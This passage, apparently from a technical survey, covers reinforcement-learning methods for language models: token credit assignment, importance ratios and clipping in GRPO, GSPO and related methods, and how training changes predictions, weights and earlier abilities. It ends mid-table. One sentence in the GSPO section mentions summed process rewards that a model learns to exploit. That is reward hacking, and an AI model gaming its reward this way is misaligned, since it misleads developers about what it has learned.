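Hu and colleagues tested DATC against GRPO and other ways of assigning token credit, starting from the same lightly fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Method | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 |
| DATC with weights shuffled within each response | 32.62 | 26.99 |
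| P2T (estimated effect of replacing a token) | 36.40 | 29.68 |
| RED (change in score after each token) | 13.21 | 22.30 |

The shuffled version is the control that TGDPO lacked. It uses the same set of weights but assigns them to the wrong tokens, and it did worse than weighting every token equally. The gain in this experiment therefore depended on which tokens received which weights. RED divides the reward in a plausible way but did badly. It scores the response up to each token and treats the change in score as that token's reward, which requires the reward model to judge unfinished text. A version of DATC that used only the size of the gradient, without its direction, did even worse, scoring below 2 per cent on both tests.

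The gains from DATC depend on the starting model. For the instruction-trained Qwen3-14B, DATC raised AlpacaEval only from 72.8 to 73.7 and Arena-Hard from 73.6 to 74.9, gains smaller than the standard deviation across three runs. For the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, it raised AlpacaEval from 21.6 to 27.1. DATC increased computing time by 5.7 to 9.1 per cent.

Hu and colleagues extract information that the response's score alone doesn't contain, but they infer it from a model of preferences rather than from a new judgement of the token. The gradient also describes the effect of a small change to one embedding with all the other text held fixed, whereas replacing a word is a large change, and the policy might have continued differently after it. Whether anyone can verify this kind of token credit is a question for human oversight.

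### When the right tokens are known

Some tasks do supply new information about every token. In generative document retrieval, a model answers a query by writing the identifier of a relevant document, such as its title and web address or a short series of code tokens. The training data contain the right document for each query, and therefore its identifier.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval*, compute a reward for each token. They run a frozen, fine-tuned model over the correct document's identifier and save its internal state at every position. During reinforcement learning, they compare the policy's internal state at each position with the saved one and use the similarity as the token's reward. A token that leads towards the right document can be rewarded even if a later token makes the identifier wrong.

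One comparison kept GRPO and changed only the granularity of the reward. With finer rewards, R@1, the percentage of queries for which the top result is the right document, rose from 39.10 to 39.60 on one dataset and from 48.80 to 50.02 on another, relative gains of 1.3 and 2.5 per cent. The complete method gained 3.56 and 3.99 per cent over DDRO, an earlier preference-based method, so finer rewards probably account for only part of that improvement.

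The experiment only partly carries over to open-ended text. An identifier has one correct sequence, so each generated token can be compared with the correct token at the same position. But a question about the Moon landing has thousands of good answers, and rewarding resemblance to one of them would penalize a good paraphrase. Zhao and colleagues draw the same contrast, describing each identifier token as a step in a route through the document collection. For ordinary text, the closest equivalent may be distillation, in which a second model supplies a target for every next token in whatever the policy has written, though the credit each token receives is only as good as that model.

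The size of the gain is harder to generalize. Token rewards here came from a known answer and still added little more than a point at most, which is a reason to expect only modest gains from methods that have to guess them. But identifiers are usually much shorter than reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. It is easier to work out which tokens earned a single reward when the sequence is short, so reliable token rewards could help more in long responses, where they are also much harder to obtain.

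## Training stability and the unit of correction

Long responses also make training less stable, partly because a model usually learns from text that an earlier version of it wrote. Training methods can correct for the difference between versions token by token, segment by segment or for the whole response at once.

### Why the samples are out of date

A model generates tokens one after another, so extra hardware can't make a single long response finish much sooner. Developers therefore generate a large batch of responses together, split it into mini-batches and update the model on each in turn. In one MiniRL setting, Zheng and colleagues used 8,192 responses for eight updates, so by the last update the model had changed seven times since generating them. Some systems also keep generating responses during training, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

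Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even at the first update, when both programs have identical weights, they can give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

### Importance ratios and clipping

In symbols, a token's importance ratio is

wₜ = p(yₜ | sₜ) / p_old(yₜ | sₜ)

where p_old is the policy that wrote the text. Suppose the old policy split evenly between 1968 and 1969, and the current one gives 1969 a probability of 60 per cent. Ten old samples contain about five of each year. Weighting each 1969 by 1.2 and each 1968 by 0.8 makes them count as six and four, as they would in fresh samples.

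The correction becomes unreliable when the policies are far apart, so PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio. For each token they maximize

min( wₜAₜ, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

The clip function replaces any value outside a set range with the nearest limit. With limits of 0.8 and 1.27, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates once its probability has risen by more than 27 per cent since sampling, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent. The rule does not limit the update's weight when the probability has moved in the other direction, so a token with a negative advantage that has become three times as likely gets an update with a weight of 3.

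### Three ratios for one response

Suppose a model's whole response is "Apollo 11 landed safely", and its token probabilities have changed as follows since it wrote the text:

| Token | Probability when sampled | Current probability | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| landed | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| safely | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.60 |

The full-sequence ratio is the product of the four token ratios, 1.386, so the current policy is about 39 per cent more likely to write this response. Such products become extreme in long responses. If each of 10,000 tokens became just 0.1 per cent more likely, the full-sequence ratio would be about 22,000. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that a few responses with huge ratios can then dominate the average.

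Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) instead takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a response of T tokens with a full-sequence ratio of W, it uses

g = W^(1/T)

Here g is the fourth root of 1.386, or 1.085. GSPO gives every token in the response this weight and clips either the whole response or none of it.

A ratio averaged over many tokens changes much less than a single token's ratio, so GSPO needs much tighter limits. Its developers used 0.9997 and 1.0004. If the response above has a positive advantage, GRPO with limits of 0.8 and 1.27 clips only "safely", while GSPO clips all four tokens. If the advantage is negative, GRPO clips only "landed" and GSPO clips nothing.

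The normalization puts responses of different lengths on a common scale, so the same limit allows longer responses to drift much more in total. At g = 1.0004, a response of 1,000 tokens has become about 1.5 times as likely, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times as likely. *ReSPO* (2026) describes this dependence on length as a bias.

### GSPO's argument and experiment

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that GRPO misuses importance ratios. These ratios correct for outdated samples only when averaged over many of them, but GRPO usually has only one token sampled after any given text. In their view, the token ratios therefore add noise instead of correcting anything. The noise builds up over long responses, and clipping amplifies it. They proposed that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", so a method that rewards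 whole responses should also apply the correction to whole responses.

The argument for matching the unit of correction to the unit of reward is weaker than it first appears. A single weighted sample is noisy, but the noise can average out across a batch and over many updates. A whole response is also a single draw, from a much larger set of possibilities than a token is. GSPO keeps its ratios steady mainly by taking a root of the product of the token ratios, and matching units does not by itself require that step.

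The experiment gives GSPO stronger support. The Qwen team trained a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, split each batch into four mini-batches, and tuned GRPO's clipping range for a fair comparison. Training with GSPO was stable throughout. With the same compute, GSPO achieved higher training rewards and better results on mathematics and programming tests than GRPO. The team had also seen GRPO runs collapse so badly that returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings didn't help.

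GSPO did better than GRPO even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. But the two methods differ in the ratio, the unit of clipping and the tightness of the limits, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. Because GSPO clips whole responses, it also discards more than 10 per cent of those with a non-zero advantage, according to *DCPO* (2025).

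### Mixture-of-experts models

This experiment uses a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. After each update, about 10 per cent of the experts activated for the same response differed from those activated before it. A token's probability can therefore change sharply because the router selected different experts, even if the weights have barely changed.

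GRPO did not converge normally on this model without Routing Replay, a technique that records which experts the old policy used and makes the current policy use them again when computing the ratios. Routing Replay takes extra memory and communication, and may prevent the model from using its full capacity. GSPO converged without it, because a jump in one token's ratio has less effect when averaged over the whole response.

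*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) addresses differences between the experts chosen by the generation and training programs by replaying the choices made during generation. The choices recorded for Routing Replay become outdated after a few updates, so *PR2* (2026) adds a prediction of how the router will change.

### A defence of token ratios

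Later in 2025, the Qwen team defended MiniRL's token ratios with a short calculation. If each token ratio is 1 plus a small change δₜ, then

w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T ≈ 1 + Σₜ δₜ

and the gradient of the token-level objective approximates that of the whole-response objective. In the Apollo example, the changes add up to 0.50, which gives 1.50 instead of the true 1.386. If every change were a tenth as large, the approximation would give 1.050 and the true value would be 1.049.

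The team tested token-level correction on another 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early if either clipping or Routing Replay was missing, but a token-level method that used both could train stably. Replaying the training program's routing choices worked better with two updates per batch, while replaying the generation program's choices worked better with four or eight. Stable runs reached similar peak scores whether they made one update per batch or several. The experiments did not include GSPO, so they don't show whether it works better than token-level correction.

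With only one update per batch, the importance ratio corrects only for the mismatch between the programs used for generation and training. Removing it still made training collapse quickly in the Qwen team's experiments. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), by contrast, reports that the LGPO method trained stably without importance ratios, while GRPO became unstable without its correction and clipping. The difference may come from the set-ups. The Qwen team deliberately increased the mismatch by generating text at lower numerical precision than it used for training, whereas one of the LGPO experiments used an ordinary three-billion-parameter model.

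### GSPO in other settings

Other groups have found GSPO less reliable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that GSPO worked with a wide range of clipping limits, unlike GRPO-style methods, but still had stability problems. The paper recommended CISPO, which limits the size of each token's ratio without dropping the token from the update.

In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) compared GRPO, GSPO and CISPO on Qwen3-8B-Base. CISPO collapsed whether or not they delayed the use of each batch by two rounds. With the delay, GRPO and GSPO had much lower rewards and oscillated severely. In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw GRPO and GSPO collapse as responses grew longer.

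Cai and colleagues identify two weaknesses in correcting whole responses. One passage whose token probabilities have shifted a lot can cause GSPO to discard the whole response, even if the probabilities of its other tokens have barely changed. Large shifts in opposite directions can also cancel in the average, so a response stays within the limit even though parts of it are far out of date.

### Bias and variance

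Several papers in 2026 analyzed the problem in terms of bias and variance. A biased correction gives the wrong average update even with unlimited samples, while a correction with high variance may be right on average but far off in any one batch.

Token ratios are biased because they adjust only for the choice of the current token and ignore how the model reached it. If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to write a certain opening, text that follows this opening is twice as common in the old samples as it would be in fresh ones. Updates from that text should therefore count half as much.

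Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, use the product of the ratios up to and including the current token:

cₜ = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₜ

For "landed", this cumulative ratio is 1.10 × 1.05 × 0.75, or 0.866. The full-sequence ratio also includes the 1.60 for the later token "safely". Ratios for later tokens average 1 over the old policy's samples, so in this analysis they add noise to the update for "landed" without correcting anything.

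| Correction | Weight on "landed" | Unbiased? | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio (GRPO) | 0.75 | No | Low |
| Full-sequence ratio | 1.386 | Yes | High |
| Length-normalized ratio (GSPO) | 1.085 | No | Reduced by the root |
| Cumulative ratio | 0.866 | Yes | Lower than full-sequence |

When the two policies are close, the variance of the full-sequence ratio is about T/t times that of the cumulative ratio up to token t, where T is the length of the response. At the 100th token of a 1,000-token response, it is about ten times as high.

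Zhang and colleagues' proof of unbiasedness assumes that a token's advantage depends only on the text up to that token. Their algorithm, Cumulative Token Policy Optimization (CTPO), instead gives every token the response's GRPO advantage, which also depends on the text the old policy wrote after that token. The cumulative ratio doesn't correct for that later text, and clipping introduces further bias.

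The bias of token ratios also depends on the objective. Han and Hu show that, without clipping, token ratios give an unbiased gradient for a different objective, which measures improvement over the old policy in the situations the old policy reaches. This is consistent with the Qwen team's approximation, because the two objectives nearly agree when the old and new policies are close.

### Correcting for the text so far

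Cumulative ratios spread out as a response gets longer, so a fixed clipping range affects late tokens far more than early ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a range of 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20 per cent of late ones. CTPO therefore widens its limits on a logarithmic scale in proportion to √t, where t is the token's position. In the experiments, the upper limit was about 1.05 for the first token, 1.65 for the hundredth and 4.9 for the thousandth. The widening limits kept the share of clipped tokens at around 5 to 10 per cent throughout a response.

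They trained two models to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python code, and averaged accuracy over four competition tests:

| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO with fixed clipping | not tested | 55.7 |
| CTPO | 51.4 | 58.8 |

On the larger model, the cumulative ratio with fixed clipping did almost no better than GSPO. Nearly all of CTPO's lead came from the widening limits, and most of that came from one test, AIME 2025, where they raised the score from 55.5 to 65.0. On HMMT 2025, CTPO scored 48.0, below GRPO's 51.5. The results therefore support matching the clipping limits to a token's position more clearly than they support the cumulative ratio.

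Cai and colleagues found the raw cumulative ratio highly unstable in their experiments, which allowed responses of up to 20,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for CTPO. Their method, TAPO, takes the geometric mean of the ratios up to each token. For "landed", that is the cube root of 0.866, or 0.95. This reduces the variance but makes the correction inexact. TAPO also tightens its limits as the response gets longer, because the geometric mean varies less with length, whereas CTPO widens its limits because the product of the ratios varies more.

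Lei and colleagues' method, MinPRO, avoids long products by multiplying each token's ratio by only the smallest ratio before it. For "safely", this gives 0.75 × 1.60, or 1.2. A single improbable choice early in a response therefore reduces the weight of every token after it.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, TAPO averaged 41.0 per cent on four mathematics tests, compared with 35.1 for GSPO and 27.7 for GRPO. But the eight token-level methods in the same comparison ranged from 27.7 to 40.5, with RIPO scoring highest. That range is wider than the gap between GSPO and GRPO, so other design choices can matter at least as much as the unit of correction.

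The unit of clipping can also differ from the unit of correction. Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026) explain in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* that GMPO, an earlier method, clips each token's ratio before taking the geometric mean over the response. In Cai and colleagues' mathematics tests, GMPO and GSPO both averaged 35.1. Glazyrina and colleagues replace clipping's sharp cutoff with a gradual one, so a token counts less the further its ratio is from 1.

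### Correcting by segment

*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) corrects each segment separately. It smooths the entropy of the model's predictions along the response and places segment boundaries at its prominent peaks, at least 64 tokens apart by default. Each segment's ratio is the geometric mean of its token ratios. If "Apollo 11" and "landed safely" were separate segments, their ratios would be 1.07 and 1.10.

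HISPO changes the unit of credit as well as the unit of correction. It divides the response's advantage among the segments, giving larger shares to those with higher average entropy. For example, two segments with average entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 would get 27 and 73 per cent of the advantage.

Lai-Dang and Shin trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with LoRA and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems, estimating the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct. HISPO beat the best of GRPO, GSPO and another token-level method on all six sets, by an average of 2 points. When they sampled new answers from the HISPO and GSPO models, HISPO's average lead was 1.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to +4.2. Its lead in average accuracy was 0.25 points, and that interval also included zero.

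In development tests, HISPO had higher average accuracy than GRPO when segment boundaries were at least 64 tokens apart, but lower accuracy when the minimum was 128. HISPO's responses grew from about 650 tokens to more than 1,100 during training, longer than most responses from the other methods. Lai-Dang and Shin did not test the boundaries, segment ratios and entropy weights separately, so the source of any gain remains unclear.

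*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) treats each turn of a multi-turn agent as a segment with its own geometric-mean ratio. Turn boundaries are easier to justify because they mark where the agent stopped and received a response from its environment.

### Correction and credit are separate choices

GSPO and GRPO both give every token in a response the same advantage, so comparing them doesn't test whether different tokens should receive different amounts of credit. GSPO's success is therefore not evidence against token-level rewards. The principle of matching the unit of correction to the unit of reward doesn't favour whole-response rewards either, because if each step had its own reward, each step would be corrected separately.

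Zheng and colleagues also introduced GSPO-token, a version that accepts a separate advantage for each token. Without clipping, its gradient for one response is

g × (1/T) Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | sₜ)

The ratio g still comes from the whole response, but the advantage Aₜ can differ between tokens. The method is numerically identical to GSPO when all the advantages are equal. When they differ, clipping can stop updates from some tokens and not others. For example, if g is above the upper limit, tokens with a positive advantage stop contributing to the update, while those with a negative advantage still contribute.

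The main methods combine the two choices in different ways:

| Method | Unit of credit | Unit of correction |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | Token |
| GRPO | Response | Token |
| GSPO | Response | Response |
| GSPO-token | Token | Response |
| CTPO | Response | Text up to each token |
| HISPO | Segment | Segment |

The GSPO experiments did not test GSPO-token, so they don't show how well token-level credit works with whole-response correction. Zheng and colleagues proposed GSPO-token for multi-turn tasks, and *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, describes it as an option when a task needs finer advantages. Neither version of GSPO can make up for faulty rewards, such as summed process rewards that a model learns to exploit, because importance ratios correct only for outdated samples.

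## What changes after training: token choices, weights and earlier abilities

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, yet the model's predictions at most positions are nearly the same after training as before. Researchers have compared models' token predictions, weights and performance on unrelated tasks before and after training. The changes are often narrow even when each response gets only one score, and the source of the training text seems to explain this narrowness more than the reward does.

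### Most token predictions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with one score per response. One version, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser upper clipping limit, which lets a token's probability rise by 28 per cent instead of the usual 20 before the updates stop.

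Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The team ran the base model over the same answers and measured how far the two models' next-token predictions differed at each position, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure averages the KL divergences of the two predictions from their midpoint. It gives the same value whichever model comes first, and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The team's threshold for a high divergence was 0.10, which is about the value produced when the probabilities of two tokens shift from 50 per cent each to 90 and 10 per cent.

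The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. DAPO also improved more on these problems, rising from 8.2 per cent to 44.8, while SimpleRL rose from 8.2 to 25.5. DAPO has no KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain why most of its predictions barely changed.

These percentages probably make the changes look a little sparser than they are. The team counted only the most likely tokens that together make up 70 per cent of the probability, because the models sampled only from those. If a token's probability rises from 75 to 99 per cent, it is the only token counted both before and after training, so the measured divergence is zero. The general pattern still held when the team estimated the full distributions. Mathematical text is also predictable in many places, and the model was already confident at most of the unchanged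 positions. After "4 × 3 =", for example, a competent model will write 12 with or without further training.

Predictability alone doesn't explain how many positions change, because supervised fine-tuning changed far more of them than DAPO or SimpleRL did in the same base model. The team fine-tuned it on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the divergence rose throughout the response. They chart the difference but don't give a percentage. The comparison also varies both the training method and the source of the training text, since the fine-tuned model learned from another model's text while the DAPO and SimpleRL models learned from their own.

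### Where the predictions change

On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach. Safety training also has its largest effect on the first few tokens. The divergence rose a little again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied a great deal, with large changes scattered throughout.

A token's identity is a poor predictor of whether training changed the prediction at its position. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at DAPO's high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences were at positions that had hardly changed.

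Even where the divergence was high, training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already favoured. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. In about 30 per cent of cases, it was also the base model's first choice. Only about 5 per cent of DAPO's first choices at these positions, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a probability below 1 per cent in the base model. DAPO was the stronger model and had more of these unlikely choices, so the team suspects that they matter despite being rare.

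When a seven-billion-parameter model was trained with DAPO, lowering the upper clipping limit from 0.28 to 0.2 changed its predictions at fewer positions but made the largest changes larger. Both runs used the same reward, so how widely a model's predictions change depends partly on how training limits the update.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

To test whether these few positions account for the better scores, the team swapped tokens between the two models. In the first test, the base model wrote the answer, and the team compared both models' predictions before each token. Where the divergence exceeded a threshold (0.03 for SimpleRL on AIME 2024), the trained model chose only the next token. In the reverse test, the trained model wrote the answer and the base model chose the tokens at high-divergence positions.

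| Problems | Trained model | Main writer | Swapped tokens per response | Accuracy without swaps (%) | Accuracy with swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23 | over 25 |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 25.52 | under 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23 | over 44 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |
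| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3 | over 14 |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.73%) | 12.71 | under 4 |

The counts leave out positions where both models picked the same token. In the first row, SimpleRL chose the token at about 75 positions, and its choice differed from the base model's at 38 of them. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 swaps scored slightly higher than SimpleRL alone.

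The tests in which the base model wrote are more convincing. Inserting another model's words into a model's reasoning could lower its accuracy for many reasons, but arbitrary insertions would be unlikely to triple it.

The answers can differ in more than 4 per cent of their words, because each swap changes the context for all the text after it. If the trained model writes "Wait" where the base model would have written "So", it may go on to recheck its work and produce completely different text. The team found that most of the swapped tokens were plausible, and that a human reader would often see the two choices as interchangeable. Accuracy also rose steadily with the number of swaps, so no single swap was responsible for the improvement.

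The experiment can't identify the important tokens before training, because choosing the positions requires the trained model's predictions. The team did try using divergence during training, by multiplying each token's advantage by

w = 1 + 0.3 ( σ(α · KL) − ½ )

where KL estimates how far recent updates have moved the prediction at that position. A positive α gives recently changed positions a weight of up to 1.15, and a negative one lowers their weight to as little as 0.85. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 42.5 per cent with ordinary DAPO, 45.1 with the first weighting and 44.9 with the second. Opposite weightings therefore helped almost equally, which makes it doubtful that the gain came from concentrating on the right tokens.

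### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared the weights of public models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. In their main comparison, between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

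They also repeated the count with stricter tolerances, which changed some of the figures considerably:

| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ (%) | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 | 87.6 |
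| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0 | 71.8 |

KTO, which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, has the highest share of unchanged weights at the usual tolerance but a lower share than PRIME at the strictest one. An appendix lists a model with only 53.2 per cent of its weights unchanged at the usual tolerance, so 68.5 per cent isn't a firm lower limit.

PRIME, which adds process rewards to the outcome reward, changed a slightly larger share of its model's weights than DPO changed in the eight-billion-parameter Tülu model. The gap is 4.3 percentage points at the usual tolerance and 0.8 at the strictest, but the models also differed in their starting points and training data.

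In a second comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the method by running DPO on the same model PRIME had started from. DPO left 87.1 per cent of the weights unchanged and PRIME left 77.0 per cent, so the method with finer rewards again changed more. But PRIME also trained on different data and sampled new responses during training, and either difference could explain the gap. The two methods tended to change the same weights. PRIME changed 59.1 per cent of the weights that DPO changed, compared with the 23 per cent expected by chance.

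### Few weights, many directions

A change to a small share of the weights can still be complicated. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, and one measure of how complicated an update to a matrix is is its rank, the number of independent patterns it contains. An update that changes only the 1,000 diagonal entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has rank 1,000, the highest possible, though it leaves 99.9 per cent of the entries untouched. An update can also change all million entries and have a rank of only 1, if every row of the update is a multiple of the same row.

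The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured resemble the diagonal case. In four models, the average rank of the updates was between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the maximum. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly through the layers, so no single layer or component held what the model had learned. The weights of the normalization layers hardly changed.

They then tested whether the unchanged weights had mattered to the training. After a complete run, they recorded which weights had changed, then trained again from the start with all the others frozen. For DPO, 94.0 per cent of the resulting weights matched those from the first run, and for PRIME 90.5 per cent. With a tolerance ten times looser, all of them matched. The second models also scored slightly higher on average, at 41.9 against 40.3 per cent for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 per cent for PRIME. Like the token swaps, this can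 only be done after the fact, because the first run is needed to identify which weights to train.

### Unchanged, or rounded away?

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trace it to bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that moves by less than half that distance rounds back to its old value. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

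Rounding also helps explain why the tolerance matters so much for some models. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can change and still count as unchanged at the usual tolerance. The KTO model evidently had many such changes.

The counts suggest that reinforcement learning changes weights by less than supervised fine-tuning does, since both kinds of model were stored in the same format. The Qwen Pilot Team measured the size of the changes directly in *Sparse but Critical*, dividing the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights by the total size of the weights before and after training. With equal numbers of examples and training steps, this ratio was 2.4 times as large for supervised fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning in a 32-billion-parameter model, and 6.9 times as large in a seven-billion-parameter model.

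### Large and small parts of an update

Rank also doesn't measure how large the patterns in an update are, because it counts a tiny pattern the same as a large one. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured their sizes with singular value decomposition, which writes an update as a sum of rank-one patterns and gives the size of each. They trained Qwen and Llama models with DPO and GRPO, using LoRA adapters that limit each update to 64 patterns. In one DPO run, the largest pattern grew about twelvefold between an early checkpoint and the end of training. In all 12 combinations of model, method and data, a few patterns became noticeably larger than the rest, but the smaller ones remained.

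Zhang and colleagues called the 16 largest patterns the head and the rest the tail, then loaded each part separately into the original model. The table gives the results for a DPO run that favoured multi-step tasks. Familiar tasks resemble the training data, unfamiliar ones require the model to apply what it learned more widely, and trap tasks penalize shortcuts.

| Part of the update loaded | Familiar tasks (%) | Unfamiliar tasks (%) | Trap tasks (%) |
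|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 8.6 | 32.9 |
| All | 21.0 | 1.3 | 46.0 |
| Head | 2.6 | 17.5 | 45.4 |
| Tail | 15.9 | 8.3 | 29.9 |

The tail alone had almost no effect, while the head alone changed the scores a great deal. The complete update had improved the model's ability on familiar tasks but nearly eliminated its small ability on unfamiliar ones. The head alone instead destroyed most of the model's ability on familiar tasks and doubled its ability on unfamiliar ones. In a second run, which favoured short tasks, the head alone scored below the original model on all three kinds of task.

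The useful part of an update and its side effects don't separate neatly by size. The tails from the two runs also weren't interchangeable. When Zhang and colleagues combined the head from one run with the tail from the other, the result behaved much like the head alone and didn't recover the performance of the complete update.

They also tried keeping only the head or only the tail after every training step. Keeping only the head recovered a small part of the gain. Keeping only the tail left the average scores identical to the original model's, perhaps because the procedure erased each step's learning before it could accumulate. All these interventions used LoRA, so the results may not carry over to training that can change every weight freely.

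### Drift and forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained some models through GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others through supervised fine-tuning, with correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. To make the comparison fair, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new and old abilities.

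The GRPO models learned the new tasks with almost no loss on six unrelated benchmarks. The fine-tuned models lost more of their earlier abilities as they improved on the new tasks, most sharply in mathematics. Fine-tuning produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Forgetting rose with KL(q ‖ p), where q is the starting model and p is the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. The usual penalty puts the two models in the opposite order. Shenfeld and colleagues studied the relationship most closely in a small network that learned to sort pictures of handwritten digits into odd and even. Any even digit was a correct answer for an even picture, so the network could be right in many ways. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation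 in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure. For the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

Supervised fine-tuning on correct labels calculated to require the least drift in the small network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning therefore protects against forgetting only through its tendency to find solutions close to where it started.

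The question about the pens and the notebook shows where this tendency comes from. Suppose the model answers "17" 45 per cent of the time and "£17" 15 per cent, and is wrong otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and rewards both correct forms equally, so in the ideal case it keeps their 3:1 ratio and ends at 75 and 25 per cent. The KL divergence from the starting model, in the usual direction, is then ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Fine-tuning on a dataset that always uses "£17" can also make the model perfectly accurate, but the divergence is ln(1/0.15), or about 1.90.

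Shenfeld and colleagues prove that with a right-or-wrong reward, policy gradients lead to the policy closest to the starting one among those that are always correct. The proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't fully satisfy, but it shows that a single reward for the whole response can be enough to favour a small change.

Other theorems link drift to forgetting more directly, but only loosely. *TMS* (2026) considers scores between 0 and 1 and proves that the average score on a task can't change by more than

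E[ √( 2 KL(p ‖ q) ) ]

where the average is over that task's prompts. Once the divergence reaches 0.5, the limit is 1 and rules nothing out. That happens quickly in long responses, where an average of 0.0005 per token is enough at 1,000 tokens. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar limit. Both results also require the divergence on prompts from the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, and they say that they have no mechanistic explanation for why that should predict forgetting.

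### A weaker link in later experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, in Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation with a given result. They then measured the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were:

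| Task learned | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain | REINFORCE: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
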